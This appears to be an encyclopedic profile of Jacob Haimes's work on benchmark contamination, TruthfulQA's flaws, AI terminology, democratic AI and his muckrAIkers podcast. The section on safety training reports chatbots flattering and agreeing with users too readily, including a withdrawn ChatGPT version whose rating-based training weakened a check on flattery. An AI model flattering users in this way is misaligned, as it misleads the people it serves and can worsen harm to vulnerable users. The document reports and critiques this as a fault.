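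GSM1k also shows that a gap need not come from leaked test questions. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8k problems and showed almost no drop, while another model had a large drop without assigning the problems especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also raise scores by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Developers can do either deliberately without intending to deceive anyone.

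### Research since 2024

Later work suggests that the effect of contamination depends on more than whether a model saw the test. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues challenge the assumption that a small amount of contamination invalidates a benchmark. They varied the size of the model (up to 1.6 billion parameters), the amount of training text and the number of times a test question appeared in it (up to 144). The models are small by current standards, but the experiments control exposure directly, while researchers using a retro-holdout can only infer it from scores.

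Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) describes a method that detects leaked questions and rewrites them without changing their difficulty. It reduced inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8k and 19.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Phi-3's MMLU score fell by 6.7% and Mistral's by 3.6%. Rewording removes any advantage that depends on a question's exact wording, but a model that has learned the underlying answer may still benefit from the leak.

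Developers often clean their training data by deleting text that shares word sequences with a benchmark. The blog post *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that this catches copies of the test but misses paraphrases, commentary and training data produced by a model that had already memorised the answers. The post also cites Haimes's 16-point result as a finding about TruthfulQA without mentioning that the new questions covered only one category, which makes the result seem broader than it is.

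TruthfulQA has problems that a retro-holdout would not reveal. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) described a flaw in the multiple-choice version that could inflate scores, and released a corrected version. They found that models scored about the same on both versions, so the flaw had probably mattered little so far. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of the benchmark's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model could use that pattern without knowing any facts. New questions that copy the old style would share this pattern, so scores on both the old and new questions would be too high, and the measured inflation could still be zero.

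Keeping questions private avoids some of these problems, but only for a time. To test a company's model, researchers usually have to send it their questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a few problems in reserve, and promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Haimes's team published Retro-Misconceptions, parts of which were online from January 2024, so it is reliable only for models whose training data ends before then. The team suggested that benchmark makers withhold some questions, regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark once a significant gap appears. They admitted that this puts a heavy burden on the makers.

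### What Haimes and McGregor say about evaluation

Haimes returned to the subject in a December 2025 episode of Into AI Safety, *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*. McGregor is a machine-learning safety researcher who started the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms caused by AI systems. Haimes described a "benchmarking crisis". He had counted at least ten papers on better evaluation at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and said that more had followed a year later but practice had changed little. McGregor attributed this to the field being "drunk on progress". He said that training against benchmarks produces more capable systems, so researchers accept losing the ability to measure them.

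McGregor also pointed out that the hidden questions in any holdout come from the same source as the public ones, whereas safety depends on how a system handles situations its builders did not sample. A retro-holdout is designed to match the original benchmark as closely as possible, so it can show that a score is inflated, but even an uninflated score may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use.

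McGregor's project BenchRisk examines how a benchmark could mislead people who rely on it. Haimes expected TruthfulQA to do extremely badly. He objected to its name because a company can cite a high score as proof that its model is truthful, which Lin and colleagues never claimed. Their scoring counts a model that answers "No comment" to every question as perfectly truthful, so they also measured how informative the answers were. Haimes doubted that benchmark makers would assess their own work, since they almost never use existing documentation standards. McGregor said his team would score more benchmarks itself, starting with those that companies cite when they release models.

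They differed most over who should fix the problem. Haimes was angry that outside researchers do "essentially free labor" when developers could have tested their models properly themselves. McGregor replied that companies under competitive pressure will not reliably do so, and that change has to come through markets or regulation. He has begun working on AVERI, a non-profit that aims to audit the most advanced models. Haimes wanted to punish developers who neglect testing, and said that with meaningful legal liability "the problem solves itself". McGregor agreed that liability is powerful. He welcomed insurers' moves to exclude AI risks from their policies, because he thinks the worst situation is uncertainty about who bears a risk. But courts and insurers would need trustworthy measurements to decide whether a developer had been careless, so liability could increase the demand for good tests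 without supplying them.

Haimes also asked how researchers can share their work openly when a good benchmark depends on withholding information. McGregor talked about the market's need for reliable safety information but did not say how much of a test should stay secret.

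## Essays and the muckrAIkers podcast: criticism of how AI is described and governed

Haimes has measured an overstated claim about AI only once, in the retro-holdout study. In his essays and on the podcast muckrAIkers, he mostly argues about words such as "open source", "emergence", "democratic" and "safety". He thinks using these terms loosely does harm because lawmakers and the public rely on them to make decisions.

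### Open source and shared weights

Open source software comes with its human-readable code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. By early 2024 Meta and Mistral were calling downloadable language models open source. Haimes (2024) objected in *"Open Source AI" is a lie, but it doesn't have to be* that a download contains only part of what makes a model.

He divides a model into its architecture, its training process and its weights. The architecture is the structure of the neural network, which ordinary code can describe. The training process includes the methods, the data and the snapshots saved along the way. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Haimes compares them to an executable file, which a computer can run but a person cannot usefully read. Someone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from the start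 or find out what it learned from. He proposed four names:

| Term | What the developer releases | Haimes's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Enough to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI | Amber, Crystal, OLMo, OpenELM, Pythia |
| Shared weights | Weights that are easy to obtain | Llama 3, Gemma, Mixtral |
| Open release | Either of the above | All of the above |
| Closed source | Access only through the owner's service | GPT-4 |

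Models called "shared weights" fall short for different reasons. Meta's licence for Llama 3 bars some users and some uses. Mistral's licence has no such limits, but the company disclosed very little about its training data, which its founder called a competitive advantage. Haimes accused both companies of using the label to look generous while lobbying for lighter regulation. He did not oppose releasing weights, which he thought had significantly advanced AI safety.

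One of his supporting arguments is wrong. He said that developers cannot store the training data for every model because the largest text dataset was about 44,640 gigabytes. His own inputs give a figure closer to 42,000, and either amount fits on a few large hard drives. Copyright and competition better explain why companies keep the data private.

A commenter, Anish Tondwalkar, pointed out that the Initiative's draft did not require developers to release training data. Mistral's models had an open source licence, so they seemed to qualify, and Tondwalkar suggested a fifth term. Haimes replied that the draft still required documentation of the data, which Mistral had not provided, and that he would gladly reclassify the models if it did.

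The Initiative's final definition, published in October 2024, supports his reply. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber and Crystal met this standard and Mixtral did not. But developers can still withhold the data itself, so even a model in Haimes's most open category may be impossible to rebuild exactly. Most people now call models in his middle category "open-weight" instead of using his name for them.

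### Emergence

Haimes's other 2024 essay on terminology, which Krawczuk reviewed, is about the word "emergence". In everyday use it means that something has appeared or become known. In the study of complex systems, which has used the term since 1875, it describes behaviour that nobody can explain by looking at the parts alone, such as the flocking of birds. Machine-learning researchers added another meaning in the early 2020s, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Some of them also define a large language model as a language model with emergent abilities, which makes the definitions circular.

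Haimes objected because the word "emergence" had entered policy discussions. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had cited emergence as a reason not to release powerful models openly, and members of a US House committee had mentioned it in a letter to the head of the national standards institute. Haimes thought the term made deliberation slower and more confused. He also argued that the companies could have anticipated the surprises it described and were negligent for not doing so.

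He relied partly on work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who showed that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises gradually from 80% to 95%, the share of problems it solves rises sharply, from about 11% (0.8¹⁰) to about 60%.

This explains the graph but does not remove the policy concern. Someone using a model to attack a computer network needs the whole attack to work, so the jump in complete successes matters. A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024), found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's general ability to predict text passed a threshold, even with smoother scores. Some abilities are therefore easier to forecast from how well a model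 predicts text than from its size, but forecasting where a new threshold lies remains hard. Haimes was right that the word is confusing, but his charge of negligence needs evidence that the companies could have made such forecasts, and he offered none.

### Public input into AI

In 2025 Haimes wrote an essay on "democratic AI" for the Odyssean Institute, which develops methods for public decision-making. He distinguished letting more people use and build AI (democratising access) from giving the public a say in how companies design and deploy it (democratising governance), and his criticism was about governance.

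OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. The results were only advisory, and Haimes compared the programme to market research. Anthropic went a little further. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have a sample of Americans help write rules for a chatbot, and it used those rules in part of the model's training. The participants had no say over the rest of the model's development or whether to build it. Haimes took vague entries in the resulting list, such as "AI should be more convenient", as a sign that the organisers had told participants too little about the task or the technology.

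His description of who held power is accurate, but whether it makes the projects failures depends on what one expects of an early attempt. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya and colleagues call Anthropic's project one of several "initial steps" in a promising direction. Their framework, Democracy Levels, ranks organisations by how much decision-making they hand over to a democratic process, so a company can start with advice and move towards binding decisions. Haimes would reply that nothing obliges a company to take the next step. He has the better argument here, because a company can get good publicity at the first level and stop there.

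Haimes is less convincing about the alternative. The institute's Odyssean Process combines structured questioning of experts, computer modelling of possible futures and deliberation by citizens. He presented it as better suited to preparing participants, but the institute had not yet run the full process and planned to do so in 2026. The essay cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that more participation is the wrong remedy and that existing government processes should become more democratic. That criticism would apply to the Odyssean Process too, unless a government agreed to act on the results.

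### How muckrAIkers works

Haimes has made muckrAIkers with Igor Krawczuk since 2024. In each episode they go through recent AI news, research or company documents. In *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, Haimes complained of "imprecise sensationalism" in discussion of AI and said the show was meant to help people understand the motives behind it. muckrAIkers had 29 episodes by late 2026.

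Krawczuk, who has a doctorate and uses AI coding tools at his company, usually makes the bolder claims and has called himself the stronger "AI hater" of the two. Haimes often qualifies what Krawczuk says and admits that he understands the finances less well. *muckrAIkers* is openly partisan, but the hosts publish corrections. In the notes to an episode on the AI bubble, they warned listeners that their figure of $64 billion in blocked data-centre projects came from a campaign that favours data centres.

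In a December 2024 episode, Haimes and Krawczuk went through the system card for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. In the episode notes, they call such cards "press-releases-in-disguise" and say companies have turned a tool for transparency into marketing. The episode's chapters cover invented answers, copyright, bias, attempts to bypass safeguards and tests by outside evaluators.

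Good evidence supports part of this. OpenAI (2024) introduced the card by crediting o1's reasoning with state-of-the-art results on certain safety benchmarks, and it left out the tests that the US and UK safety institutes had run. More fundamentally, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the tests had not used the final model, and he called this unacceptable for a release that advanced what AI could do. OpenAI did name the versions it had tested, so a careful reader could discover this, though Mowshowitz noticed it only after writing a full draft.

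Baack et al. (2026) observe that developers still promote benchmark results in system cards and press releases with each new model, despite growing doubts about what the results mean. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquired its training data, because the system card for two later models named only broad categories such as public internet data.

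"Press release" is still too harsh a description of the o1 card. OpenAI used the same introduction to warn that greater intelligence could increase risks. OpenAI also included findings from two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, which a company that wanted only publicity would have left out. Mowshowitz thought Apollo's findings were very good and METR's "rather scary".

### Whether safety training harms users

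The hosts' most unusual argument is that AI safety has made chatbots more dangerous. Haimes and Krawczuk's *AI Safety for Who?*, released in October 2025, starts from the human tendency to treat things as people. Some users believed that even ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that turned their statements back into questions, had feelings. Modern chatbots encourage this tendency much more strongly because using them is like texting a friend.

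Krawczuk connects this to alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human values. If people think of AI as a mind with values, he says, they check those values by comparing its behaviour with a person's, so they train it to behave like a person. A model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it is given and does not consistently present itself as someone. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests as a helpful assistant that says "I". Companies then often train it towards the answers that human raters prefer, which can reward flattery. Krawczuk concludes that without AI safety there would be no current wave of flattering chatbots, or of the mental health crises associated with them.

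Haimes accepted most of this but objected to the word "cause". He said that mental illness has many causes, and he preferred to call the chatbot a catalyst or triggering risk factor. Krawczuk agreed but maintained that a particular person would probably not have had that episode at that time without the chatbot.

Haimes put more of the blame on business. Companies sell chatbots as "everything machines". He described terms of use in which Anthropic ruled out therapy but allowed "wellness", and argued that users cannot reliably tell the two apart. His girlfriend, a runner, once tried a marathon plan from a model whose maker had advertised that use, and judged that the plan could injure someone.

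The evidence supports the argument's premises better than its conclusion. People do form attachments to chatbots, and Haimes has since interviewed two people who work on the resulting psychological harm. But the hosts relied on news reports and general psychology. They had no data comparing people who use a humanlike chatbot with people who use a plainer one, which would test the claim directly.

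The best reply is that companies would have built humanlike assistants anyway, because people find them useful. Krawczuk says that usefulness is why developers do instruction tuning. The clearest case of flattery points to commercial incentives more than to safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Safety researchers study flattery as a fault, and Apart Research's DarkBench benchmark tests for it. Methods developed for alignment did help produce the humanlike chatbot, so the field has some responsibility, but Krawczuk's claim that there would be no problem without it goes too far.

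Their remedies do not depend on that claim. They want developers to state what a product is for, test it for that purpose and accept liability when it fails. A chatbot that people use for mental health support would have to meet the standards for other mental health software. Krawczuk suggested using the permits for testing self-driving cars as a model. Haimes answered that such rules work only when companies act in good faith, and that Tesla had found ways around them.

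They also disagreed about using the term "AI safety", which Krawczuk thinks is itself harmful. Haimes dislikes "AI" and prefers "machine learning", but he keeps using the popular terms because they help him reach people and find funding. He recommended that people entering the field do research showing where chatbots fail to meet the standards of the products they replace.

### The claims about scaling and value, one year on

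In November 2024 several news outlets reported that making models larger was no longer improving them as much as expected. The muckrAIkers episode *The End of Scaling?* examined those reports, along with economic forecasts and a paper on the limits of running models with less precise numbers. The hosts, Haimes and Krawczuk, stated their own position in *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic*, recorded in December 2025.

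Krawczuk had changed his mind about coding tools. His company had given Anthropic's Claude Code a file of instrument readings with no column headings and asked it to make something of them, and it produced a good viewer on the first attempt. He now believed that AI could automate any "rote" task, meaning one a person can do without thinking once they have started. This included building a standard web application, but not working out with a customer what it should do. He expected programmers to spend their time directing AI and checking its work. Haimes said he had always thought the tools were useful for some things, but worried that people who had not written the code would miss its faults.

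Both still dismissed artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a marketing idea. They credited the progress to years of engineering for one field, and Krawczuk thought other fields would need the same effort. Code suits AI because a computer can run it and report whether it works, so endless feedback for training is easy to get, unlike in laboratory work.

The prediction about programmers has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but the limit to rote work has not. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution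 of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Finding such a proof is not rote work by any sensible definition. Mathematics does fit Krawczuk's point about feedback, because a computer can check a formal proof. His doubts about less structured work also have some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for employees on any task taken from its own work.

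Krawczuk also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had not completed a pretraining run since late 2024 and had relied on later stages of training. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and researchers measure it by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability:

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct next word)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. In an early scaling law from OpenAI, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and each further tenfold increase cuts it by a smaller absolute amount.

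METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures to calculate that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining was clearly still producing gains, even if the rumour was true when Krawczuk repeated it. The figures come from one company and measure how well its models predict its own code, so they may not apply equally to other text. They also do not show that model size alone caused the faster fall. Ordinary scaling laws predict a slowdown, so better methods or data probably contributed, which partly supports the hosts' emphasis on engineering.

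Their economic claims have a mixed record. Krawczuk said that no single company would win the whole market, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely. He also said that investors were pulling back, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to November 2026, to $115.8 billion. Both hosts called AI a bubble. Krawczuk expected a crash, though he thought the leading companies might survive it by raising enough money. None had come by early December 2026, but most customers still see small returns. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

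The hosts had anticipated that people would use AI's successes to dismiss every other complaint about it. muckrAIkers' *The Mythical AI Bear*, from March 2026, disputes a viral blog post that, in the hosts' view, caricatures criticism of AI. The hosts defend concerns about code quality, lost jobs, copyright and the decline of craft. Most of these concerns remain valid after the progress of 2026, and better models strengthen the one about jobs. The chapters also cover the objection that AI will "never be AGI", which has held up worst because it depends on what the technology cannot do.

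In a later 2026 episode, *Bored in the AGI Era*, Haimes explained why he had stopped paying close attention to new models. Krawczuk argued that it was still worth tracking where the companies' story differs from the evidence.
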